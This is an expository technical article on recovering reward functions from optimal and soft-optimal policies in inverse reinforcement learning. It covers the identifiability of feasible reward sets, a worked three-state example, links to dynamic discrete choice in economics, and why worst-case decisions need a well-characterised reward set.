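# Recovering rewards from optimal and soft-optimal policies, and worst-case decisions over the rewards that remain possible

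## Policies, rewards and why one would recover a reward from a policy

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward, which scores each step an agent takes, and searches for a policy (a rule giving the probability of each action in each state) that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a demonstrator's observed policy and infers the reward. The demonstrator may be a person or a trained network. Usually many rewards lead to the same policy, so even perfect knowledge of the policy narrows the reward only to a set, called the feasible set. Researchers call this partial identifiability. It matters most when the reward will be used in an environment where the demonstrator has never acted, because rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the old environment can lead to opposite actions in the new one. One response is pessimism, which means choosing the policy whose worst result,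 over all the rewards that remain possible, is least bad.

### Origins of the problem

The question first arose in control engineering. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), Kalman set out to find every performance index (cost criterion) for which a given control law (policy) is optimal. For linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic costs, he showed that a stable control law is optimal for some such cost if and only if its return difference, a measure of how strongly the feedback loop acts on a signal, has an absolute value of at least one at every frequency. Some stable laws fail this test and so are not optimal for any cost of this kind.

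In the 1970s, economists took up the related problem of inferring utility functions from observed choices, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. The economists wanted more than a good description of behaviour because Robert Lucas had argued that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model fitted to the old rules will mispredict behaviour under the new policy. An analyst who knows people's utility functions can work out their new decision rules.

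Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in an extended abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), and Cao and colleagues credit him with observing that it is ill-posed. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They named degeneracy, the large size of this set, as a key issue. For example, a constant reward makes every action optimal and so fits any behaviour. They proposed a heuristic that prefers the reward separating the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives, which a linear program can find efficiently. This convention selects one usable reward but gives no evidence that the demonstrator had that reward.

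### States, values and advantages

Most of the theory concerns Markov decision processes. Such a process has states $s$, actions $a$ and dynamics $T(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A reward $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each action in each state. The discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the return of a run is the discounted sum

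$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t).$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to a return of 2.

The value of a policy $\pi$ in a state is the return it earns on average from there, $V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G \mid s_0=s]$. The action value fixes the first action and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s').$$

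The advantage is the difference between them, $\mathrm{Adv}^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$. A positive advantage means that taking $a$ once in $s$ and then following $\pi$ is better than following $\pi$ throughout.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lets the reward depend on the next state as well. Within a single environment this adds nothing, since averaging over next states yields a reward $r(s,a)$ that gives every policy the same value. But this equivalence holds only for the dynamics used in the average, so the distinction matters when the dynamics change. For example, a bonus for entering a room is no longer interchangeable with a bonus for the action that led there if that action now leads somewhere else.

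### Optimal and soft-optimal policies

An optimal policy has the highest expected return. Write $Q^{*}$ for the action values of an agent that behaves optimally from the next step on. An optimal policy then satisfies

$$\pi^{*}(a\mid s)>0 \quad\text{only if}\quad Q^{*}(s,a)=\max_{a'}Q^{*}(s,a').$$

The optimal advantage is zero for the best actions and negative for all others. An observer learns little about the reward from a demonstrator who takes only the best actions. If the demonstrator always goes left, the observer can infer that left is at least as good as right, but not how much better it is, because a gap in advantage of 0.01 produces the same behaviour as a gap of 100.

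A soft-optimal policy maximises expected reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus is the entropy of the action probabilities, $H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The temperature $\lambda$ sets its weight:

$$V^{\pi}_{\lambda}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\big(r(s_t,a_t)+\lambda H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

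This problem has a unique solution, which Cao and colleagues write as

$$\pi_{\lambda}(a\mid s)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q_{\lambda}(s,a)-V_{\lambda}(s)}{\lambda}\Big),\qquad V_{\lambda}(s)=\lambda\log\sum_{a}\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q_{\lambda}(s,a)}{\lambda}\Big),$$

where $Q_{\lambda}$ is the action value with future entropy bonuses included. Every action keeps some probability and better actions get more. A high temperature flattens the choice, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero the policy becomes an ordinary optimal one.

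The noise is useful to an observer. Taking logarithms and comparing two actions in the same state gives

$$Q_{\lambda}(s,a)-Q_{\lambda}(s,b)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_{\lambda}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\lambda}(b\mid s)},$$

so the action probabilities measure how much better one action is than another, which an optimal policy conceals. What they measure is a difference in action values, though, and an action value mixes the immediate reward with everything that follows.

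Skalse and Abate give one reason to think that the entropy term captures something about how people behave. A traveller who sometimes makes mistakes may choose a direct train over a slightly faster route with several connections, because a single mistake matters more on the faster route. Skalse and Abate also stress that no simple behaviour model (an assumed rule by which a reward produces a policy) describes humans accurately in every detail. Another common model, Boltzmann rationality, applies the same exponential formula to the ordinary values $Q^{*}$, which leave out future entropy.

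### Why pessimism needs a reward

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) puts the general principle in one line: "Behave as though the world was plausibly worse than you observed it to be." Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give it a formal version. Their agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover a fixed share of its belief, for instance 95 per cent. From this set $\mathcal{M}$ it computes

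$$\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} V^{\pi}_{\nu},$$

the policy whose lowest value across the retained models $\nu$ is highest. Pessimism about goals keeps the same shape. The dynamics are now known, and a set of candidate rewards takes the place of the set of world-models. (Minimax regret is a variant that looks at the return lost in place of the return earned.)

If every conceivable reward counted, rather than only the plausible ones, any policy would have an arbitrarily bad worst case, and the rule would recommend nothing. Evidence about the demonstrator therefore has to narrow the set first. The guarantee also requires the set to contain the true reward. Cohen and Hutter assume that their agent gives the true world-model some prior probability, and an agent that is pessimistic about goals needs a corresponding assumption about the true reward.

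The minimum in the formula is taken over values, which can't be computed without a reward. A policy network maps a state to action probabilities. An engineer can run it in a new environment and record which states it reaches, but its output doesn't include how good those states are, so there are no values from which to take a worst case.

An agent could try to be cautious without any reward by taking only actions that the demonstrator has already taken in the same state. Cohen and Hutter think this rule may suffice for a weak agent in a simple environment. In a complex environment, however, the exact same state hardly ever recurs. And if the environment has changed, an action that the demonstrator once took in a state may no longer be safe there.

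The designers of a trained network know the reward they trained it on, but its behaviour may fit a different reward better. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the team moved it to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This behaviour fits "move right" better than the training reward, "reach the coin". It also fits "go to the tall wall at the end", and the team had to run further experiments to favour moving right over seeking the wall. They liken the problem to the unidentifiable rewards of inverse reinforcement learning.

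These agents had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts returns during training. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and the critic had learned different proxies for the coin, so the critic's value estimates would have misled an engineer who used them to infer what the actor pursues.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls an environment non-distinguishing for a true goal and a proxy goal if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Training in such an environment never penalises optimal pursuit of the proxy. The paper proves that if the share of distinguishing environments in training is no larger than the shortfall from optimal performance tolerated in training, a policy can pursue the proxy everywhere and still pass as nearly optimal. The proposed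 remedy changes the training and assumes a reliable reward signal in the distinguishing environments. Someone who has only the finished policy has to reason about which goals it could be pursuing.

A recovered reward is attractive for this purpose because it can, in principle, be used in environments with different dynamics. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast it with a cloned policy, which stays tied to the dynamics it was trained on. Once the new dynamics are known, a reward assigns a value to every policy there, including policies the demonstrator never used. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues also warn that demonstrations in one environment determine the reward only up to an ambiguity specific to that environment. This ambiguity matters a great deal for judging what the demonstrator would want in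 another environment, though it need not matter for plain imitation, since, as Skalse and Abate note, an inferred reward can be adequate for imitation without matching the demonstrator's real aims.

### Going left or being in A

A small example illustrates the difficulty. An agent begins in a state called Start and can go left to state A or right to state B, both with certainty. A and B are absorbing states, each with a single action that leads back to the same state, so the agent collects that state's reward at every step from then on. The discount factor is 0.5 and the temperature is 1. The demonstrator is soft-optimal and goes left with probability 0.8. We assume the observer knows this probability exactly, as if from unlimited observations of the choice.

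By the formula for comparing two actions, left beats right in action value by $\log(0.8/0.2)=\log 4\approx 1.39$. Here are two rewards that produce this gap:

- Under $r_{\text{left}}$, the action left pays 1.39 and nothing else pays anything.
- Under $r_{\text{A}}$, both actions at Start pay nothing, and A pays 1.39 at every step. Staying in A for ever is worth 2.77, and since the agent arrives one step later, the discount halves this to 1.39.

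In the target environment, where someone wants to use the recovered reward, left now leads to B and right leads to A. Everything else is unchanged. A soft-optimal agent would behave as follows.

| Reward | Chance of going left, original environment | Chance of going left, target environment | More likely final state in the target environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_{\text{left}}$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | B |
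| $r_{\text{A}}$ | 0.8 | 0.2 | A |

Suppose an engineer copies the demonstrator's policy into the target environment. Without the entropy bonus, the copied policy has an expected return of about 1.11 under $r_{\text{left}}$ and about 0.28 under $r_{\text{A}}$. Neither return can be computed from the probability 0.8 alone. A pessimist who considers only these two rewards would judge the policy by the lower return, 0.28.

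The phrase "a reward for going left" is ambiguous, because the agent could be rewarded for the action itself or for entering A. In the original environment, a reward $r_{\text{A}}$ of 1.39 for the step from Start into A has the same effect as $r_{\text{left}}$, but in the target environment the agent receives it for moving right. Watching the agent longer at Start in the original environment cannot distinguish the two rewards, because under both it goes left with probability 0.8 on every visit.

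## Writing down every reward consistent with a policy

The rewards $r_{\text{left}}$ and $r_{\text{A}}$ are two of the infinitely many that fit a demonstrator who goes left with probability 0.8. A pessimist needs all of them, since any reward left out could be the one under which a policy does badly. An analyst who knows the policy, the dynamics and the discount factor can write down the whole feasible set after choosing a behaviour model. The set consists of all solutions to a list of linear inequalities if the demonstrator is optimal, or linear equations if the demonstrator is soft-optimal. In practice the analyst has to estimate the policy from limited observations, which makes the set uncertain, but the exact case shows how much ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data.

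### Inequalities from an optimal demonstrator

If the policy $\pi$ is optimal for some unknown reward $r$, then no action has a positive advantage, since otherwise the demonstrator could get more reward by taking it.

The converse also holds. The value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average of the action values $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, weighted by how often $\pi$ takes each action. If no action value exceeds this average, then every action that $\pi$ takes must match it exactly, so $V^{\pi}(s)$ is also the largest action value in the state. This is the Bellman optimality equation, and only the optimal value function satisfies it in every state. The feasible set for an optimal demonstrator is therefore

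$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{opt}}(\pi)=\Big\{r:\ r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)V^{\pi}(s')\le V^{\pi}(s)\ \text{ for all } s,a\Big\}.$$

For a fixed policy $\pi$, the value $V^{\pi}$ is linear in the reward $r$. Let $T_{\pi}$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under $\pi$, and let $r_{\pi}(s)$ be the average reward that $\pi$ collects in state $s$. Then $V^{\pi}=(I-\gamma T_{\pi})^{-1}r_{\pi}$, so each condition in the set is a linear inequality in $r(s,a)$. To test a candidate reward, an analyst solves this linear system for $V^{\pi}$ and checks that no advantage is positive.

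In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked with a simpler case, in which the reward depends only on the state and the demonstrator takes a single action $\pi(s)$ in each state. The immediate reward is then the same for every action, so it cancels from the comparison. What remains, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives for students, is that the demonstrator's action must lead to next states with at least as high an expected value as any other action. Substituting the formula for the value gives

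$$(T_{\pi}-T_{a})(I-\gamma T_{\pi})^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every action } a,$$

where $R$ lists the rewards of the states, $T_a$ holds the transition probabilities when the agent always takes action $a$, and each state contributes one row.

The restriction to state rewards is substantial because it rules out, before we look at any behaviour, that the demonstrator likes an action for itself. In the example with Start, A and B, if the demonstrator always goes left, these inequalities hold whenever the reward at A is at least the reward at B. The reward $r_{\text{left}}$ cannot be written in this form because it rewards an action.

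Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep rewards for actions and use a form from earlier papers that constructs the feasible rewards directly. They state it for tasks of fixed length with rewards between −1 and 1. In the discounted setting, and without limits on the size of the reward, it becomes

$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)V(s')-c(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}[\pi(a\mid s)=0].$$

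Here $V$ is any function of states, $c(s,a)$ is any non-negative number, and the last factor equals 1 if the demonstrator never takes $a$ in $s$ and 0 otherwise. Every such choice of $V$ and $c$ gives a feasible reward.

Averaging both sides over the actions that $\pi$ takes removes the term with $c$, which applies only to actions that $\pi$ avoids. This leaves $r_{\pi}=V-\gamma T_{\pi}V$, the equation that defines the value of $\pi$. It has only one solution, so the freely chosen $V$ is the value of $\pi$ under the constructed reward. The actions that $\pi$ takes have an advantage of zero, and the others have an advantage of $-c(s,a)$. None is positive, so $\pi$ is optimal. Conversely, solving the definition of the advantage for $r(s,a)$ puts any feasible reward into this form.

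The construction also shows that when the demonstrator takes one action per state, the feasible set has the same dimension as the space of all rewards. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The analyst can choose $n$ values of $V$ and $n(k-1)$ non-negative values of $c$, which also total $nk$. Knowing an optimal policy exactly therefore rules out some rewards but doesn't determine any of the $nk$ numbers.

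A demonstrator who mixes between actions reveals more about the reward, because all the actions it takes in a state must be equally good, and each extra action therefore removes one dimension from the set of consistent rewards. But Metelli and colleagues point out that it matters only which actions the demonstrator takes, not with what probability. An analyst who treated the demonstrator in the example as strictly optimal would conclude from its 80 per cent and 20 per cent choices that left and right are equally good.

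### Zero rewards, constant rewards and unvisited states

For a fixed policy, the advantage is linear in the reward. Multiplying a reward by 5 multiplies every advantage by 5 and changes no signs. Adding two feasible rewards adds their advantages, which are all non-positive, so their sum is also feasible. The feasible set is therefore a convex cone, a set closed under addition and under multiplication by any non-negative number. It contains the constant rewards, including zero, which are uninformative because they make every advantage zero.

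Other members of the cone are almost as uninformative. Cao and colleagues mention rewards that are positive for the demonstrator's own action and zero for any other. If the positive value is the same in every state, the reward merely restates the policy, which earns the highest possible reward at every step and is therefore optimal whatever the dynamics. If the value varied between states, a detour towards a state with a larger reward could be better.

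The always-left demonstrator makes the cone easy to draw. Write $x_{\text{left}}$ and $x_{\text{right}}$ for what the two actions at Start pay, and $x_A$ and $x_B$ for what the absorbing states pay at each step. With discounting, left has the action value $x_{\text{left}}+x_A$, right has $x_{\text{right}}+x_B$, and the feasible set is

$$x_{\text{left}}+x_A\ \ge\ x_{\text{right}}+x_B.$$

This single inequality keeps half of a four-dimensional space.

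The always-left demonstrator never visits B, and the inequality limits B's reward only from above. If A gives a reward of 1 per step and both actions at Start give 0, B's reward per step can be any number up to 1, including minus a million. The same holds for any unvisited region when the analyst sees only what the demonstrator does in the states it visits. An action that leaves the visited states must not be better than what the demonstrator did, which sets an upper limit on the value of the best plan after leaving, but no lower limit.

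Suppose B led to a thousand further states. The inequality would cap the value of the best route through them, but it wouldn't determine how those states compare with one another. If no action leads to a state from anywhere the demonstrator goes, its reward doesn't even have an upper limit, because, as Cao and colleagues note, the observer gets no information about actions there. The lack of a lower limit is a problem for worst-case decisions, because the worst rewards still possible are in the states the demonstrator avoided.

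### Equations from a soft-optimal demonstrator

A soft-optimal demonstrator reveals the sizes of differences in action values as well as their signs. Cao and colleagues turn this into an exact description of the feasible set. Their theorem assumes a policy that gives every action a positive probability and an analyst who knows the temperature $\lambda$, the discount factor and the dynamics. For every function $v$ of states, there is then exactly one reward under which $\pi$ is the soft-optimal policy and $v$ is its value function, with entropy bonuses included:

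$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Every reward that makes $\pi$ soft-optimal has this form for some $v$. The proof has two parts.

**Every feasible reward has this form.** Suppose $\pi$ is soft-optimal for $r$. Taking logarithms in the formula for the soft-optimal policy gives $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q_{\lambda}(s,a)-V_{\lambda}(s)$. By definition, $Q_{\lambda}(s,a)$ equals $r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)V_{\lambda}(s')$. Substituting this and solving for $r(s,a)$ gives the formula in the theorem, with $v=V_{\lambda}$.

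**Every reward of this form is feasible.** Now choose any $v$ and define $r$ by the formula. This direction takes more work, because $v$ was an arbitrary choice and the proof has to show that it is the value function of $r$. Let $V_{\lambda}$ be the true soft value function of $r$. It satisfies $V_{\lambda}(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a\exp(Q_{\lambda}(s,a)/\lambda)$, and inserting the formula for $r$ gives

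$$V_{\lambda}(s)=v(s)+\lambda\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\exp\!\Big(\frac{\gamma}{\lambda}\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\big(V_{\lambda}(s')-v(s')\big)\Big).$$

Let $g(s)=(V_{\lambda}(s)-v(s))/\lambda$ be the gap between the two functions in units of the temperature. The equation becomes

$$e^{g(s)}=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\exp\!\Big(\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,g(s')\Big).$$

The inner sum is an average of $g$ over next states, so it lies between the lowest value $g_{\min}$ and the highest value $g_{\max}$. The right-hand side averages the exponentials over actions, so it lies between $e^{\gamma g_{\min}}$ and $e^{\gamma g_{\max}}$. In the state where $g$ is lowest, this means $g_{\min}\ge\gamma g_{\min}$, and since $\gamma$ is below 1, $g_{\min}$ can't be negative. In the state where $g$ is highest, $g_{\max}\le\gamma g_{\max}$, so $g_{\max}$ can't be positive. Hence $g$ is zero everywhere and $V_{\lambda}=v$.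 (Cao and colleagues reach the same bounds through Jensen's inequality.)

Finally, we check that $\pi$ is the soft-optimal policy. Since $V_{\lambda}=v$, the action value is $Q_{\lambda}(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)$. Substituting this into the formula for the soft-optimal policy gives $\pi(a\mid s)$, which completes the proof.

### One free number per state

Counting dimensions makes the theorem plausible. A reward has $nk$ entries. The policy gives $k$ probabilities in each state, but they add up to 1, so only $k-1$ of them are independent, or $n(k-1)$ across all states. That leaves $n$ free numbers, and by the theorem these are the values $v(s)$. For a grid of 100 cells with four moves in each, the reward has 400 entries and the policy gives 300 equations, so 100 numbers remain free. Cao and colleagues also show that a second policy, observed under suitably different dynamics or a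 different discount factor, can determine the reward up to an added constant.

The missing information is how states compare with each other. Action probabilities show how the actions available in one state compare, but they don't directly measure how good it is to be in that state.

Subtracting one feasible reward from another cancels the term $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$ and leaves $u(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)u(s')$ for some function $u$. This difference is potential shaping with $\Phi=-u$, averaged over the next state. Adding terms of this form to any one feasible reward therefore gives all the others.

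Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this description to tasks of fixed length whose states and actions may be continuous. They prove that a change to the reward preserves the soft-optimal agent's distribution over trajectories if and only if the change is potential shaping, possibly combined with changes on a set of state-action pairs with total probability zero. For example, when actions are continuous, changing the reward for a single action value leaves the distribution the same.

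The reward can also be restricted to a weighted sum of known features, with weights $\theta$. This restriction can shrink the ambiguity considerably, because behaviour leaves a direction in $\theta$ undetermined only if moving along it amounts to potential shaping or changes the reward only on transitions that have probability zero. The undetermined directions are the same for every $\theta$, so the analyst can find them without knowing the demonstrator's reward.

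### A reward for any policy

The theorem requires only that all the policy's probabilities are positive. Setting $v=0$ gives the reward $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$, for which $\pi$ is soft-optimal. This is true even if the policy is a network with random weights. Finding a reward that fits a policy is therefore no evidence that the demonstrator pursues a goal, and observing one policy can't refute soft optimality as a model of behaviour. Strict optimality has the same weakness, since every policy is optimal under the zero reward.

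Restrictions on the reward can make the model testable. Kalman allowed only quadratic costs and found stable control laws that are not optimal for any of them. Cao and colleagues give another case, in which the task has a fixed length and the reward cannot change over time. The demonstrator's policy can still vary with the time remaining, and such a policy may not fit any unchanging reward.

The reward $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$ is also a poor choice for transfer. Its soft value function is zero in every state, so the future never affects the agent's choice. As long as the states and actions stay the same, $\pi$ remains soft-optimal under any dynamics and discount factor. An engineer who picked this reward from the feasible set and optimised it in a target environment would get the old policy back.

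Some widely used methods make a choice of this kind implicitly. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning algorithms often assume that the probability of a trajectory rises exponentially with its total reward. Cao and colleagues liken this to assuming a constant value function and a temperature of 1. In their view, many methods therefore treat the demonstrator as myopic without saying so.

### The example in numbers

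The example has four state-action rewards, since Start offers two actions and A and B offer one each. The demonstrator goes left with probability 0.8, and the temperature is 1. The theorem gives

$$\begin{aligned}
x_{\text{left}}&=\log 0.8+v(\text{Start})-0.5\,v(A), & x_A&=0.5\,v(A),\\
x_{\text{right}}&=\log 0.2+v(\text{Start})-0.5\,v(B), & x_B&=0.5\,v(B).
\end{aligned}$$

The terms for A and B contain no logarithm because an agent with only one action takes it with probability 1, and $\log 1=0$. Eliminating the three values leaves a single equation:

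$$x_{\text{left}}+x_A-x_{\text{right}}-x_B=\log 4\approx 1.39.$$

The observed ratio gives one equation in four unknowns, so three numbers remain free, one for each state. An analyst can choose any rewards for right, A and B and then calculate the reward for left. The table lists five solutions and what a soft-optimal agent would do under each in the target environment, where left leads to B and right leads to A.

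| Reward | $v$ at Start, A, B | $x_{\text{left}}$ | $x_{\text{right}}$ | $x_A$ | $x_B$ | Chance of going left in the target environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r_{\text{left}}$: left pays | 1.61, 0, 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| $r_{\text{A}}$: A pays | 1.61, 2.77, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B costs | 0.22, 0, −2.77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.39 | 0.2 |
| Logarithm of the policy | 0, 0, 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
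| Left pays a lot, A costs a lot | 1.61, −200, 0 | 101.39 | 0 | −100 | 0 | almost 1 |

The three free numbers have different effects. Raising $v(\text{Start})$ by 1 adds 1 to the rewards for both left and right. This can't influence the agent, because it leaves Start after one step and never returns. Raising $v(A)$ by 1 lowers the reward for left by half a unit and raises the reward for each step spent in A by half a unit. The agent's choice in the original environment stays the same, because left always leads to A in that environment.

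That link does not hold in the target environment. The advantage of left over right there is $\log 4-2(x_A-x_B)$, and the feasible set does not constrain $x_A-x_B$. So for any probability strictly between 0 and 1, some feasible reward gives that probability of going left.

The last row also shows that a feasible set defined by equations can still be large. An agent that receives 101.39 for going left and then loses 100 at every step in A behaves at Start exactly like one that mildly prefers A. An analyst may find such a reward implausible, but that judgement has to be based on something other than the policy.

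### Inequalities compared with equations

For a given policy, the two behaviour models lead to sets that differ in kind.

| | Optimal demonstrator | Soft-optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | No action has a positive advantage | Differences in action values equal $\lambda$ times the logarithm of probability ratios |
| Shape | Convex cone | Flat set (an affine subspace) that extends without limit |
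| Dimension, for $n$ states and $k$ actions | $nk$ if the demonstrator takes one action per state | $n$ |
| Information used | Which actions the demonstrator takes | The exact probability of every action |
| Zero reward | Always feasible | Feasible only if the policy is the one that maximises entropy alone |
| Added constant | Makes no difference | Makes no difference |

The equations are far more informative, but they need stronger assumptions. The analyst must believe that the demonstrator's randomness follows the exponential formula and must know the temperature. If the true temperature in the example were 2, the true difference in action value between left and right would be 2.77. An analyst who assumed a temperature of 1 would set this difference to 1.39 and exclude the true reward from the set, which would undermine any worst-case guarantee based on that set.

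If the temperature is unknown, the right-hand side of the example's equation becomes $\lambda\log 4$, which can be any positive number. The feasible set then contains every reward under which left is better than right. This is the always-left demonstrator's half-space without its boundary, so the observed 0.8 adds almost nothing. In larger problems, not knowing the temperature loses less information. If the probability ratio between two actions is 4 in one state and 2 in another, the difference in action value is twice as large in the first state at any temperature. In general, the unknown temperature adds at most one dimension to the $n$ already free.

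The exact form of the noise matters too. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, whose choices depend on $Q^{*}$, a similar calculation gives the feasible rewards

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+c(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\Big(c(s')+\lambda\max_{a'}\log\pi(a'\mid s')\Big)$$

for any function $c$ of states. There is again one free number per state, and the set runs in the same directions as the soft-optimal one. The extra term can shift it sideways, however, so that a reward feasible under one model may be infeasible under the other.

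No finite reward satisfies the equations if there is an action the demonstrator never takes. As an action's probability approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, and so does the reward the equations require for that action relative to the others. The inequalities can still be satisfied, because they require only that the action be no better than the ones the demonstrator takes. But if the demonstrator takes a bad action by mistake even once in a thousand visits, the inequalities imply that it values that action as highly as its usual choice.

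### The same ambiguity in economics

Economists reached the corresponding result earlier, in work on dynamic discrete choice models of people and firms. In these models, an agent, such as a worker deciding when to retire, picks one of several alternatives in each period. The payoff depends partly on the observed state and partly on a private shock that the economist cannot see. The agent maximises exactly, but the shocks make its choices look random to the economist.

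John Rust showed in 1994 that observed choices do not identify the payoffs in such models. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out how much information is missing. To determine the payoffs from the data, the economist has to fix the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the agent's current and future preferences for one reference alternative. Exactly one set of payoffs for the remaining alternatives then fits the observed choices. If the economist fixes them differently, other payoffs fit equally well. Magnac and Thesmar prove their result for two periods and note that the argument extends to any finite number.

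Magnac and Thesmar also show that when the future value of the reference alternative is unknown, but the discount factor and the shocks are fixed, the data still determine the difference in value between two plans. In the first plan, the agent chooses alternative $i$ now, the reference alternative next period, and the best available option afterwards. In the second, the agent chooses the reference alternative in both periods and the best available option afterwards. In a one-period model, the same calculation would give the difference in payoff between the two alternatives, but with more periods it gives the combined difference in current payoffs and future consequences.

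Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2015), in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, restate the result for an infinite horizon and arrive at the same count as Cao and colleagues, with one free payoff per state. The agreement goes further if the shocks follow the type 1 extreme value distribution, a common assumption that produces the exponential formula for choice probabilities. Combining the equations in Kalouptsidi and colleagues then gives

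$$\text{payoff}(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)V(s')-0.577\ldots$$

This is the theorem for soft-optimal policies with a temperature of 1. Subtracting a suitable constant from $V$ removes the extra number, Euler's constant. Private shocks and entropy bonuses are different explanations for why behaviour looks noisy, but under this assumption they lead to the same feasible set.

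Economists usually describe that set through the payoffs of a reference action $J$ instead of a value function. Write $r_a$ and $\log\pi_a$ for the lists of rewards and log-probabilities of action $a$ across states. Once the analyst has chosen $r_J$, the rest follows:

$$v=(I-\gamma T_J)^{-1}(r_J-\lambda\log\pi_J),\qquad r_a=\lambda\log\pi_a+(I-\gamma T_a)\,v.$$

The formulas also give a quick test of whether a candidate reward is feasible. The analyst uses the candidate's values for one action to calculate the rewards the other actions must have, then compares them with the candidate's values for those actions.

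A common practice is to set the payment for each state's reference action to zero. In the example, suppose the reference action is right at Start and the only available action in A and B. Setting these three payments to zero leaves a payment of 1.39 for left, which is $r_{\text{left}}$. The convention thus selects a liking for left over a liking for A, although the policy fits both equally well. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, warn that this normalisation is harmless in models without a future but not in dynamic ones.

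Kalouptsidi and colleagues show the damage in a simulated market in which a monopolist decides whether to enter and when to leave. To estimate the model, a researcher has to assume a value for the entry costs, the fixed costs or the scrap value that the firm receives on leaving. Setting the fixed costs to zero makes operating look very profitable, so the estimated entry costs and scrap values have to be high to match the observed behaviour. The resulting model fits the data exactly as well as the true one, but it overestimates how much a subsidy that cuts entry costs by 10 per cent would change turnover and welfare. Setting the scrap value to zero instead can lead to predicted changes in the wrong direction.

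The discount factor is as poorly determined as the payoffs. Magnac and Thesmar cite a proof by Charles Manski that any dynamic model of this kind makes the same predictions about observed choices as some static model, in which the agent ignores the future. This is because the reward $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$ yields the policy $\pi$ at every discount factor. Aguirregabiria and colleagues write that, without further restrictions, the model can explain the data equally well with any discount factor between 0 and 1. Writing down a feasible set for a single discount factor therefore requires an assumption that cannot be tested from the policy alone.

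## Sorting harmless reward differences from harmful ones

Many differences between feasible rewards don't matter. Doubling every reward changes no decision about which policy is best, for example, whereas replacing $r_{\text{left}}$ with $r_{\text{A}}$ reverses the best action in the target environment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a test that separates the two cases. Let $f$ be the function that takes a reward and returns the evidence, such as the demonstrator's policy. Let $g$ be the function that takes a reward and returns what the user wants to know, such as the best policies in some environment. The ambiguity is harmless for this use if

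$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\quad\text{implies}\quad g(R_1)=g(R_2)$$

for all rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$. In other words, any two rewards that fit the same evidence must give the same answer.

Whether the ambiguity is harmful depends on how the reward will be used. In the example, every feasible reward makes left the best action at Start in the original environment. The ambiguity is therefore harmless to someone who only wants to know that action, but harmful to someone who wants to know how much a step in A is worth.

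Information missing at one stage stays missing at later stages, so if the action values are too ambiguous for some use, any policy computed from them is too.

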